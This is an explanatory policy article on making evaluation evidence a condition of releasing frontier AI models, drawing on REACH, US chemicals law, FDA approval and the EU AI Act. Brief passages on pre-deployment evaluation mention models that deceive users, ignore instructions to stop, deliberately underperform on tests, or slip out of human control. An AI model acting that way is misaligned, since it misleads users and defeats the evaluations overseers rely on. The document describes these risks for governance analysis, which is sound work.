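# Making Evaluation Evidence a Condition of Releasing Frontier AI Models

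## What does "no data, no market" mean, and how could it apply to an AI model?

An evidence condition is a rule that bars a company from releasing a product until specified evidence about its safety exists, or until an authority has received or accepted that evidence. Governments apply such rules to medicines, pesticides and industrial chemicals. In the 2020s, lawmakers and researchers began to argue over whether AI should have one too, at least for frontier models. These are the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The evidence would come mainly from evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its protections against misuse work.

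The "No data, no market" rule in EU chemicals law is less strict than it sounds. A company that wants to sell a new solvent in Europe has to file data on it, but it does not have to persuade any official that the solvent is safe, and no official has to judge the quality of the data before the solvent ships.

### How REACH registration works

"No data, no market" is the heading of Article 5 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), usually known as REACH, for Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals. Where REACH requires registration, nobody may manufacture a substance in the EU or place it on the market there without registering it first. In EU product law generally, placing a product on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time, and many product duties begin then. REACH applies earlier because it also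 covers manufacture.

Each company that makes or imports one tonne or more of a substance a year must register it. Polymers are exempt, although a polymer's maker may have to register the building blocks that go into it. A company can also make or import a substance for research and development for five years without registering it. It has to notify the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which may require that only the staff of named customers handle the substance and that none of it reach the general public. An AI developer that gives a few trusted customers early access to an unreleased model is doing something similar.

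A registration file identifies the company and the substance, describes its uses, classifies its hazards, gives guidance on safe use and summarises the supporting studies. At ten tonnes or more a year, the company generally adds a chemical safety report. The company produces the data or obtains the right to use someone else's. Firms that register the same substance submit most of the study data together. The file must also indicate which parts an experienced assessor has reviewed, but the company chooses the assessor.

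How much data a company must submit depends on how much of the substance it handles each year. Annex VII of the regulation lists the minimum, which applies from one tonne and includes basic physical properties and short tests such as skin irritation. Annexes VIII, IX and X add further requirements at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. For the studies in Annexes IX and X, a company may submit testing proposals instead of finished results. ECHA examines these proposals before any testing begins, partly to prevent needless experiments on animals. A chemical that Europe uses by the thousand tonnes can therefore be on sale before its longest studies have begun.

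Tonnage stands in for exposure, on the assumption that the more of a chemical there is, the more people and rivers it will reach. AI laws usually identify frontier models by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, which stands in for capability. Regulators can count tonnage and compute fairly easily, but neither directly measures danger.

After a company submits its file, ECHA has three weeks to check that it is complete. Article 20 limits this check to whether every required item is there and expressly excludes the quality and adequacy of the data. If something is missing, ECHA sets a deadline and rejects the registration if the company misses it. If the company hears nothing to the contrary within the three weeks, it may go ahead. REACH therefore has a default rule that favours the company if the reviewer does not act in time.

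For some years, even this modest check was not thorough. ECHA's Board of Appeal found that the agency had not properly examined whether one registrant's dossier was complete, and in June 2016 staff began to check some dossiers manually. The Food Packaging Forum, a foundation that follows chemicals policy, reported that by February 2017 they had checked 1,653 dossiers, a third of those coming in. They sent 329 (20%) back for improvement. One common weakness was the company's justification for leaving data out.

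All of this is registration, a condition that a company meets by filing complete data, without needing anyone's approval. A company whose studies show that a substance causes cancer can still register it, as long as the file is complete and the classification reflects the finding. REACH has a separate procedure, called authorisation, in which a reviewer decides whether the evidence is good enough. It covers a list of especially hazardous substances in Annex XIV. After a cut-off date, a company may keep using one of these substances only for purposes that the European Commission has authorised. To get authorisation, the applicant must show either that it controls the risk adequately or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. Another procedure lets the EU restrict or ban a substance outright.

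### What later checks of the files found

The completeness check does not assess the quality of the data, so how much assurance a file gives depends on what happens afterwards. ECHA selects a share of registrations for a compliance check, in which staff compare the data with the legal requirements. They have up to 12 months to draft a decision demanding whatever is lacking. In an action plan drawn up with the Commission, ECHA said that industry then has to fill the gap. The check does not by itself take the substance off the market in the meantime.

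The legal minimum for compliance checks was at first 5% of the files in each tonnage band. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2020/507* (2020) raised it to 20%, to be met by the end of 2023 for substances at 100 tonnes or more and by the end of 2027 for the rest. The Commission raised the minimum because it had concluded from its own review, ECHA's assessments and a study by German authorities that a significant number of files probably broke the rules.

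The European Commission's *Commission proposes to improve the compliance of chemical registration dossiers* (2019) reports that about one third of the dossiers ECHA had checked failed. Industry had submitted more than 90,000 dossiers by then. The 2020 figures look much worse. According to the consultancy CIRS Group, ECHA carried out 271 compliance checks on 258 substances that year and issued 240 draft decisions asking for more information, a rate of 88%. The decisions contained 1,365 separate requests, some of them about genetic mutations and harm to unborn children.

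Neither figure can be generalized to all registrations, because ECHA does not choose dossiers at random. In 2023 it concentrated on those that might have data gaps, according to the legal news site JD Supra, so a high failure rate partly reflects how well staff chose them. A gap in a file also doesn't prove that the substance is dangerous. Still, even one third is a high failure rate when the file is the only condition for market access.

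The other limit is that most full registrations have never had a compliance check, even though ECHA met its target for checking them. Between 2009 and 2023, the agency checked about 15,000 registrations, which JD Supra gives as 21% of full registrations and about 30% of those at 100 tonnes or more.

ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases Five-Year Operation Report on REACH and CLP Regulations* gives more than 10,000 dossiers evaluated in the five years to 2025, with 1,198 decisions requiring 6,693 further items of information. One check often covers many companies that registered the same substance, so the share of checks that led to a decision is probably well above the 12% found by dividing decisions by dossiers. In 2023, 301 checks covered more than 1,750 registrations. At that ratio, 10,000 dossiers amount to roughly 1,700 checks, and about 70% of them would have led to a decision. This is a rough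 estimate and not an official rate, since some decisions will have followed from checks in earlier years.

Accounts of the same ECHA report differ in emphasis. Transition Pathways, an EU information platform, highlights improvements in the quality of dossiers. SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026) emphasizes continuing problems with the availability and quality of data, and companies that are slow to update their registrations. Both accounts can be true if the quality was low to begin with and has improved but still falls short.

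Some products are imported without the required registration. In December 2025, ECHA's enforcement forum published the results of 2,603 targeted controls on imports across 29 European countries. Inspectors found that one in three substances in mixtures lacked a mandatory registration, according to CDX's *ECHA REF-12 Results* (2025). Because the controls were targeted, the share for all imports could be much lower.

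An AI regulator would have fewer files to review than ECHA, which receives about 3,800 initial registrations a year, 361 of them for new substances, according to ChemRadar. Only a few companies train frontier models, and even with frequent releases their files might number in the dozens. ECHA checks only a sample of registrations under REACH because it receives too many to read, but an AI authority with enough expert staff could plausibly read every file.

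The EU considered overhauling REACH but abandoned the plan. The Commission announced a revision in 2020, postponed it several times and produced a draft in September 2025. Its internal quality reviewer, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, rejected the draft. On 27 April 2026 Environment Commissioner Jessika Roswall told members of the European Parliament that no proposal would follow. According to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026), she argued against reopening the law at a time when companies need legal certainty. The Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* reports that the chemical industry supported the decision and civil society groups opposed it.

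The Commission can still amend the technical annexes without Parliament's full involvement, and it could do so to ask for more data on substances made or imported in low tonnages. Registration of polymers no longer appears to be under consideration. As of 1 September 2026, it was not yet clear which of the possible annex changes the Commission would pursue (Lorusso, 2026, *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?*).

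### The American default rule

US law on new chemicals shows how much it can matter what happens by default when a regulator does not act. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before it began to make a new chemical. The company submitted the safety data it had, but the law did not require a basic set of tests. The EPA could extend the review to 180 days. If the EPA did not act in time, the company could go ahead and sell the chemical. In 2016 Congress reversed this default. The EPA must now make a finding about the risk of each new chemical before manufacture begins. If it misses its deadline, it must refund the company's fee, but the company still has to wait for the finding.

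### What the evidence about an AI model would be

Data on a chemical come from laboratory studies, while data on a frontier model would come from pre-deployment evaluation, which means testing the model's capabilities, behaviour and safeguards before release. To test capabilities, evaluators give the model tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software or solving the practical problems that would stop an amateur from growing a dangerous virus. To test behaviour, they watch how the model acts when it has tools and some freedom, for example whether it deceives its user or ignores an instruction to stop.

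Safeguards are measures that keep a capable model from being used for harm. The model may refuse certain requests, separate filters may screen its inputs and outputs, and the developer may check who holds an account. Evaluators test these safeguards by attacking them.

The result of a capability test depends heavily on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) and effort that testers use to draw out the most a model can do. A model that fails a task on the first plain request may manage it after a week of work by a skilled tester. The file on a model therefore has to record how hard the testers tried as well as how the model scored. Some developers and researchers would go further and write a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The developer then has to argue that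 the model is safe enough, rather than leaving the reader to work that out from a table of scores.

The form of release matters too. Most frontier developers keep the model on their own computers and sell access to it, so they can tighten a filter or cut off a customer later. Anyone can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model, so users can remove many of its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. A condition on release alone would not cover internal deployment, which is the developer's own use of a model it has not released. The EU's AI Act already imposes evaluation duties for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", its category for the most capable models. A model is presumed to belong to this category if its training compute exceeds a threshold. The Act uses placing a model on the market as a trigger.

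### Four strengths of condition, and five questions

An evidence condition for AI could come in four strengths. The weakest would require the developer to run specified evaluations before release and keep the results. This takes little time and reveals no trade secrets. But if the tests were careless, outsiders may find out only after something has gone wrong.

The developer could also have to file the results with an authority before release, as in REACH's registration system. The authority would then have a record to consult if something went wrong, and could identify a developer that filed nothing or filed something false. ECHA's compliance figures suggest that many filings would be inadequate if nobody read them promptly.

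A stronger condition would require the developer to file the evidence and then wait for a fixed time while a reviewer studies it, asks questions and perhaps runs its own tests. The reviewer's opinion would not by itself decide whether the model is released. To stop a release, the reviewer would have to use some further power before the time ran out, much as the EPA had to under the 1976 law. In the United States, the obvious candidate for reviewer is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. The reviewer could also be an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by government to check a developer's risk management.

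The strongest condition is approval, under which the model stays unreleased until a reviewer decides that the evidence is good enough.

The differences are clearest when an evaluation finds a serious risk. Suppose a developer finds that its new model gives an amateur real help in making a pathogen, and that its filters catch most such requests but not all. Under a duty to test, the developer meets the condition as soon as it records the result. Under a duty to file, the authority also has the result, but the release is still lawful unless another rule forbids it. A review gives officials a few weeks to object or find a legal power that applies. Approval is the only one of these requirements under which the developer has to persuade someone that the remaining risk is acceptable.

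A regime's name is a poor guide to which of these it is, because laws use words such as "registration", "notification" and "assessment" loosely. Five questions are more reliable: who produces the evidence, who reads it, and what happens if it is missing, if it is unfavourable, or if nobody reviews it in time? The chemical rules differ considerably on these points.

| Question | REACH registration | US new chemicals, 1976 law | US new chemicals since 2016 | REACH authorisation |
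|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who produces the evidence? | The company | The company, from data it already had | The company; the EPA can order more tests | The applicant |
| Who reads it? | ECHA checks completeness, then studies a share of files later | The EPA | The EPA | Two ECHA committees advise; the Commission decides |
| What if it is missing? | ECHA rejects the file after a deadline | The EPA could seek limits or a ban, but had to make the case | The EPA must limit or ban the chemical until it has enough information | The applicant risks a refusal |
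| What if it is unfavourable? | Registration goes ahead; the company must classify the hazard | The EPA could impose limits if it acted in time | The EPA must impose limits or a ban | The Commission can refuse, or allow the use if benefits outweigh risks |
| What if nobody reviews it in time? | The company may start after three weeks | The company could start | The company waits | An existing use may continue if the company applied by the deadline |

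The last row is especially important for an AI proposal. REACH authorisation is an approval procedure, yet a company that applied in time may keep using the substance while it awaits a decision. Authorisation deals mostly with chemicals already in use, where a late refusal still removes a hazard from the market. An open-weight model is a harder case, because a refusal that comes after the weights are published cannot undo the release. If the rule allows release when the review is late, it will work much like a duty to file whenever the reviewer is short of staff. If the rule instead blocks release until the reviewer decides, the developer bears the consequences of the agency's delays, and a reviewer with too few experts could hold up a safe model for months without finding anything wrong with it.

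## Why demand evidence before release instead of relying on liability?

Requiring evidence before release can delay a safe model, so it needs a strong reason, because liability law already discourages dangerous products without delaying any. A company whose product does harm may have to compensate the victims. If it expects to pay, it should take care beforehand, without anyone having to read its files or grant it permission. Liability works less well when the company doesn't know how dangerous its product is and can avoid paying by never finding out.

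### The incentive not to test

The two main liability rules are strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, and negligence, under which it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, examined how such rules affect a company's willingness to investigate. Under strict liability the company bears the whole loss, so a test is worth its cost to the company exactly when it is worth its cost to society. Under negligence, a company that never tested can avoid liability if the court considers only what it knew, because it knew of no danger to guard against. It can't use ignorance as a defence if the court also considers whether a reasonable company would have run the test.

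Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argues that American courts reward manufacturers' ignorance by placing the burden of proof on victims. Someone who develops cancer decades after exposure to a product must produce research showing that the product caused it. The manufacturer is best placed to do that research but has good reason not to. If it does none, the victim probably has no case, since neither victims nor government programmes are likely to do the studies. If it does the research and finds a long-term hazard, it gives plaintiffs their evidence, and even an exemplary testing programme brings no reliable immunity. Wagner concludes that "it is only rational for manufacturers to choose ignorance" under these conditions.

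According to Wagner, no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of the chemicals then in commerce. This figure supports the argument but doesn't prove it, because tests cost money and brought companies little reward in the market, so companies might have skipped many of them even under a better liability rule. Wagner blames the courts only in part, and notes that nobody seemed to have measured how liability rules affect testing for hidden harms.

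No rule would eliminate all ignorance, and an evidence condition can only help with questions that testing could answer. Wagner separates questions that nobody has bothered to test from questions that no feasible experiment could answer. For example, to show with 95% confidence that a chemical gives cancer to fewer than one animal in a million, researchers would have to feed it to three million animals and compare them with three million others. Testing can answer whether a frontier model can find the flaws in a given piece of software, but the question of how millions of people will behave once they have the model is much closer to the unanswerable kind.

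Wagner acknowledges that the argument is also weaker where harm appears immediately or has a recognisable sign of its cause. With AI, the cause may be easy or hard to trace. A developer that runs a model on its own computers may have logs linking the model to a cyberattack. If the attacker ran an open-weight model on their own computer, the victim may never learn which model was involved.

### A worked example

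Suppose a developer has a new model that would earn it $100 million. There is a 10% chance that the model has a serious defect, which would do $2 billion of harm, and a perfect test for the defect costs $5 million. If the developer tests the model and withholds it if it is defective, it has a 90% chance of earning $100 million and always pays for the test, so its expected profit is $85 million. Its expected profit from releasing the model untested depends on the liability rule and on how much it is able to pay.

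| Liability rule | Release untested | Test, and withhold if defective | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays only for dangers it knew of | 100 | 85 | Release untested |
| Strict liability; developer can pay 300 | 70 | 85 | Test |
| Strict liability; developer can pay 100 | 90 | 85 | Release untested |

An untested release brings in 100 and does expected harm of 200, a net loss to society of 100, so the test leaves society 185 better off. Yet the developer runs it in only one of the three cases. In the bottom row, the developer would owe 2,000 if the harm occurred but can lose only 100, and a one-in-ten chance of losing 100 does not justify the test. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. *Liability for Accidents*, a survey by Shavell (2008), covers it and also compares liability with regulation.

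The developer in this example tests if it stands to lose more than 150. That is a small fraction of the harm, so strict liability can work even when the developer could never pay for all of it. If the defect would do less than 150 of harm, society would also do better to skip the test and accept the risk.

The example leaves out other reasons to test, such as reputation and customers' demands. These have some effect, because frontier developers run many tests that no law requires. They may have less effect when a test is expensive and the harm would fall on people who never bought the product.

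### What the economic models add

The working paper *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023, revised January 2024) models these considerations formally. A single developer chooses how novel an algorithm to build. Greater novelty brings a greater benefit, *u*, and more uncertainty about harm to everybody else. The developer can first try the algorithm on a small group of users (beta testing), which reveals the harm perfectly. The developer then decides whether to release it to all *N* households.

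The developer collects the whole benefit through the price it charges, but it bears the harm as only one of *N* + 1 people. If *h* is the harm to each person, on the same scale as *u*, the developer releases the algorithm whenever *u* is at least *h*. Society would want a release only if *u* is at least (*N* + 1)*h*. Before any trial, the expected harm replaces *h* in both conditions. The developer would therefore release at once a wide range of algorithms, those between the two thresholds, that society would want to test first.

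Guerreiro and colleagues compare ways of closing the gap. Approval alone is not enough. Even if the regulator controls both testing and release, the developer builds something too risky, because the algorithms that pass still do some harm and the developer pays for none of it. Full liability solves the whole problem because the developer pays for all the harm. If the law caps its payments at its revenue, the developer still makes the right decision once it knows the harm, but it tests too little, for the reason in the bottom row of the table. Mandatory testing corrects this. Combined with capped liability, it gives the best outcome for society wherever testing is worth its cost, and the developer doesn't need permission to release.

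The worked example shows why the combination works. A developer that can pay at most 100 has to run the test and learns that its model is defective. If it releases the model anyway, it earns 100 and loses 100, so it gains nothing.

Two of the assumptions are generous when applied to frontier models. One is that evaluation reveals harm perfectly, which no real evaluation does. The other is that compulsory testing is nearly free because the trial takes up a small part of an algorithm's useful life. This is less true of a model that its developer will replace within months.

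In its May 2026 version, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) recommends approval after all. It now assumes that developers are more optimistic about the risks than the rest of society, and liability works badly on optimistic developers. If the developer in the worked example that can pay 300 believes the chance of a defect is 1% instead of 10%, it expects 97 from an untested release and 94 from testing, so it releases without testing. A tax on expected harm could correct for this if the regulator could see what developers believed, but it can't, and developers would pretend to be more pessimistic to lower their tax.

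The paper proposes a two-stage solution. The regulator first either permits immediate release or requires a trial on a limited number of users. After a trial, it decides whether the developer may release the algorithm more widely or must withdraw it. The trial is no longer assumed to be perfect. A larger trial is more likely to yield information, but some uncertainty always remains. The paper's real-world example is Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. In the paper's account, nobody forced Anthropic to do this, so the case shows that a staged release is practicable but provides little evidence about whether developers need to be compelled.

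This result depends on who is right about the danger. Guerreiro and colleagues measure welfare by society's beliefs, so in their model an optimistic developer is mistaken by definition. If the regulator is the one who misjudges the danger, the same mechanism keeps good models off the market. They also assume that a release in the first stage can be undone in the second, which is true of a model on the developer's own servers but not of one whose weights are public.

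*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) focuses mainly on what happens after release. In its model, a company first pays for experiments, then decides whether to introduce an activity or abandon it. If the company goes ahead, information keeps coming in, and enough bad news leads to withdrawal. The authors compare authorisation before introduction, compulsory withdrawal afterwards, and liability, and conclude that authorisation should be lenient wherever regulators use it. This makes sense if withdrawal can correct some of the mistakes that a lenient reviewer lets through.

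Henry and colleagues would remove liability where an activity brings large benefits to people other than the company, and use it where these wider benefits are small. Their reason is that a company captures only part of the gain from a widely beneficial activity, so the threat of lawsuits may lead it to abandon the activity altogether. Much of the disagreement about frontier models is over whether their wider benefits are large or small, and the theory can't settle that.

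Other economists favour liability more generally. Gans, in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, models two competing technologies whose harms are uncertain and finds that rules applied after the fact, especially liability, do better than advance restrictions in most scenarios. The result depends on how large the potential harm is relative to the benefits, so advance restrictions may still be better for frontier AI, where the worst feared harms are far larger than any company could pay for.

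### How approval produces evidence

Economic models can assume that a regulator orders a test and sees the result. In *An FDA for AI*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) ask what makes this possible in practice, drawing on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines. They define approval regulation as the power to require tests before a company takes a further step and to use the results to decide whether the company may proceed.

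Each power strengthens the other. The regulator usually sets a higher bar for launch than the company would set for itself, so the company runs more tests and follows the regulator's methods more closely than it otherwise would. Because the agency needs particular results to make its decision, it has a reason to check how the company obtained them. A drug company makes most of its money from its newest drugs and will apply again, so even a profitable company wants a good reputation with the agency. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) contrasts this with AI, where large companies can budget for fines. A company cannot budget in the same way for being barred from selling a product.

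On this account, the power to veto a release has most of its effect before anyone uses it. Carpenter and Ezell observe that the main cost of such a system is the experiments that come before the decision. Even a light approval rule may therefore be expensive, since its purpose is to obtain the evidence those experiments produce.

Medicines suit this system because of conditions that took decades to develop. The product is a specific molecule. The companies are known, their trials are hard to hide, and insurers and doctors make it difficult to sell an unapproved drug at scale. The regulator also knows roughly what can go wrong. Doctors can define and measure liver damage, for example, and trials are often large enough to estimate how often it occurs.

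Frontier AI lacks several of these conditions. The product is hard to define, because a developer or customer can change what a model can do by fine-tuning it or connecting it to new tools. The company that deploys a model may not be the one that built it, and may lack the access or expertise to test it properly. The most serious problem for an approval system is that nobody has a full list of the possible harms or reliable probabilities for them. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, to the stress tests that regulators apply to financial firms. Both are biased towards scenarios that people have already imagined. Supervisors ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, but the tests didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

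AI developers are also supervised less than banks. US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and AI developers faced nothing comparable when Carpenter and Ezell wrote. They are more hopeful about detecting unreported projects, because training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the companies supplying it may notice. Training methods that need less computing power, or a move abroad, would weaken this check. They judge that the conditions for effective approval may not exist yet, but stress that this does not prove approval can never work.

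### Delay, false assurance and learning through use

Delay is the most obvious drawback of requiring approval. In the worked example, nine models in ten are safe, and a review would hold up all of them. How much the delay matters depends on the harm a defect could do. If a defect does 2,000 of harm, even a permanent ban would be better than an untested release, because the ban yields nothing and the release loses 100. If a defect does only 300 of harm, the test is worth just 15 to society, and a delay that cost the developer a sixth of its earnings would cancel the gain. Delay is therefore a good reason to limit any approval rule to the few models that might do extreme harm, but not a good reason to exempt those models as well.

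Critics also distrust the people who would hold the veto. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in 2026 that a power to decide when a model is safe enough would lead to industry capture, political favouritism and legal uncertainty. It considered the risk of retaliation especially high for a product that people use to create speech. But Cato also considers informal vetting by the White House worse than a formal licence, because a process set up by Congress would have to give public reasons and allow appeals. Its objection to political abuse therefore applies to loosely defined review at least as much as to approval, and any review stage would need published criteria and a route of appeal.

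False assurance is the more serious objection, I think it fair to say, among people who accept that the dangers are real.

 

Suppose the test in the worked example catches only half of the defective models. The other half reach the public with a regulator's approval, and society's overall expected loss is 10. That is much better than the loss of 100 from an untested release, but worse than no release at all. Users who trust the approval may also take fewer precautions.

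One reply is to leave liability in force after approval, so that the developer still has a reason to look for what the official test missed. Carpenter and Ezell point out that approval and liability already coexist in many fields. Agencies can also demand further studies after a product goes on sale, but by then they have given up much of their leverage. For new drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do such studies (31%) five years later.

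The remaining objection is that some dangers show up only in use. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that the only way to deal with the risks properly is to "ship product and learn". As Guerreiro and colleagues summarise the literature, Gans showed in 2024 that learning about social costs through adoption can justify spreading AI faster, provided that adoption is reversible. Acemoglu and Lensman, by contrast, found reasons to delay when people learn about the risk of disaster over time, whether or not they adopt the technology. The case for releasing early therefore depends on whether we learn about the danger through use, and whether we can still act on what we learn.

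Ottaviani and Wickelgren's *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (2024) studies cases where information arrives only through use and the activity is hard to reverse. It examines the best mix of review before and after the activity begins, and when a regulator should promise not to reopen its decision. For AI, a limited release to selected users provides some of that information while remaining easy to reverse, but it works less well for harms that appear only at scale.

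Another option is to reform liability itself. *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner, 2022) proposes requiring companies to disclose what they know about widespread harms and to investigate what they have deliberately left unknown. Applied to AI, this would remove the reward for ignorance without giving an agency a veto over releases. But a small developer still could not pay for a catastrophe, and if the duty to investigate took effect only after harm had occurred, the evidence would come too late for the first victims.

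Governments could also introduce approval in stages. *Certified Safe* (2024) advocates serious consideration of approval for frontier AI, but sets out preparatory measures governments should take first. American drug law also developed gradually. The 1906 statute let the federal government inspect drugs and remove them once they were on sale. Later laws required review before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962. Crises prompted the stricter rules, and advances in pharmacology and statistics made them workable. Carpenter and Ezell see a weakness in repeating that path with AI, because the most severe harms might be hard to recover from.

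## What must a developer show before placing a model on the EU market?

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce the risks they find, but it does not require them to get approval before release. Most of the detail about what developers must show, and when, comes from a voluntary code of practice, so the requirements depend partly on whether a developer has signed it.

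The Act applies to every company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including those based in California or Hangzhou. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and took effect in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the current text with the changes marked. The Omnibus postponed many duties for other kinds of AI, but it did not change the articles that classify the most capable models, set their developers' duties and let the European Commission enforce those duties. The law firm Steptoe also reads the Omnibus as neither suspending nor deferring the duties on general-purpose models.

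### Which models pose "systemic risk"

Article 51, reproduced in its current form in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, puts a model in the systemic-risk category if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has them once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, using criteria such as its size and number of users.

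Under the European Commission's text of *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan their computing budgets in advance, so the notice should normally arrive well before release. It must show that the model meets the threshold, but it need not contain anything about safety. The developer may also use the notice to argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model stays in the systemic-risk category.

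The threshold may soon cover far more models than its drafters intended. The experts who chaired the drafting of the code's safety chapter said in July 2025 that they had written it for about 5 to 15 companies. Their statement, which opens the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, cites estimates that hundreds of models could exceed 10^25 operations within a few years. The Commission can change the threshold, but the version of the Act in force at the end of July 2026 still had the original number. A low threshold burdens the regulator as well as the companies, because the regulator has to divide its attention between frontier models and models well behind them.

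### What the Act itself requires

Article 55 gives the developers of these models four duties:

- They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour.
- They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level.
- They must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.
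- They must protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack.

The Act excuses open-source developers from some of its documentation duties, but not if their model poses systemic risk.

Article 55 does not say when the evaluation must take place, but *Recital 114* calls for evaluating a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". A recital is part of a law's preamble, which helps courts interpret the articles but creates no duty by itself. A court would probably still follow this one, because Article 55 requires developers to mitigate risks that stem from placing a model on the market, and they can hardly do that without first looking for those risks.

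The Act by itself requires the developer to test its model and keep the results in technical documentation, which Article 53 requires it to give the AI Office on request. A developer that has notified the Commission of its model does not have to submit any test results unless asked.

### The stricter rule for high-risk systems

The Act is firmer about timing for high-risk AI systems. These are applications for sensitive purposes, such as choosing job applicants or controlling borders, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. For most of the sensitive purposes on the Act's list, the provider does the check itself. Some biometric systems, and products that already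 need outside inspection, such as many medical devices, must go to an independent assessor called a notified body. If the notified body refuses a certificate, the product cannot go on sale.

A company that builds a CV-screening tool on a frontier model will have to complete an assessment before selling the tool, although the model's developer needed none to release the model. A likely reason is that the tool has one purpose to check it against and a general-purpose model does not.

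The stricter rule will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Omnibus also makes the AI Office responsible for certain third-party assessments when a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model. The Commission must delegate this work to notified bodies. Some frontier developers' products will then need a third-party certificate before sale, but it will cover the application, not the underlying model.

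### From framework to release decision

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* specifies what Article 55 leaves open. Its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments for developers of systemic-risk models.

A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document explaining how it will assess and limit the risks of its models. The framework divides each risk into tiers, usually according to what a model can do, and describes the protections each tier requires. It also estimates when the company's models will reach a tier that none has reached yet. The company must finalize the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give the AI Office a copy. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR,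 a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, shows what a hypothetical developer's framework might look like.

For each new model, the signatory then identifies the systemic risks. It must always consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for others. It analyses each risk by evaluating the model and gathering other evidence, such as incident reports, to work out how the harm could happen, how likely it is and how severe it would be.

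The company then decides whether the risks are acceptable by comparing the results with its tiers, leaving a safety margin for what the tests may have missed. It may proceed if they are, but otherwise it has to hold back or restrict the model, add protections and assess it again.

This is the closest that EU rules come to requiring a developer to withhold a model because of bad test results. However, the developer sets the tiers and makes the decision. It must state in its framework whether outsiders, including governments, have any influence on that decision, but it can give them none. Under the chapter, the developer in the earlier pathogen example, whose filters miss some dangerous requests, would have to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. Another developer with the same results but a stricter framework might have to withhold its model.

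### The Model Report and its deadline

The company gives its explanation in a Safety and Security Model Report. It describes the model, justifies its decision to proceed and says what circumstances would undermine that justification. It also reports how it ran the evaluations and what they found, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation so that readers can check the company's interpretation of the scores. It attaches any available reports from outside evaluators. The company sends all of this to the AI Office, unredacted except where national security law requires redactions.

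The report is due by the time the company places the model on the market. The company can deliver the full version up to 15 business days later if the AI Office has received an interim report and considers the company to be acting in good faith. The interim report must contain the justification for proceeding and any important changes in the wider risks, but it need not include the full evaluation results.

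Suppose a signatory releases a model on Monday, 1 March 2027. It must have settled its framework by 15 February, and the AI Office should have a copy by 22 February. The Model Report is due on 1 March, or on 22 March if the company uses the extension. With the extension, people could be downloading an open-weight model for three weeks before the AI Office has the full test results. Even without it, the AI Office may first see the results on the day of release.

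After release, signatories have to report serious incidents. Once they learn that the model may be involved, they have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

### Who tests the model, and how hard

The chapter by Samwald and colleagues also sets standards for the tests themselves. Testers must try to draw out at least as much from the model as realistic attackers could, and must take precautions against a model that deliberately underperforms. They should have access to a version with as few safeguards as possible, since refusals can hide what a model can do. They also need enough computing power for long and repeated runs. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days of testing for most risks and methods. A company could do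 all of this and still miss a dangerous capability, because nobody can be sure that a test has drawn out everything a model can do.

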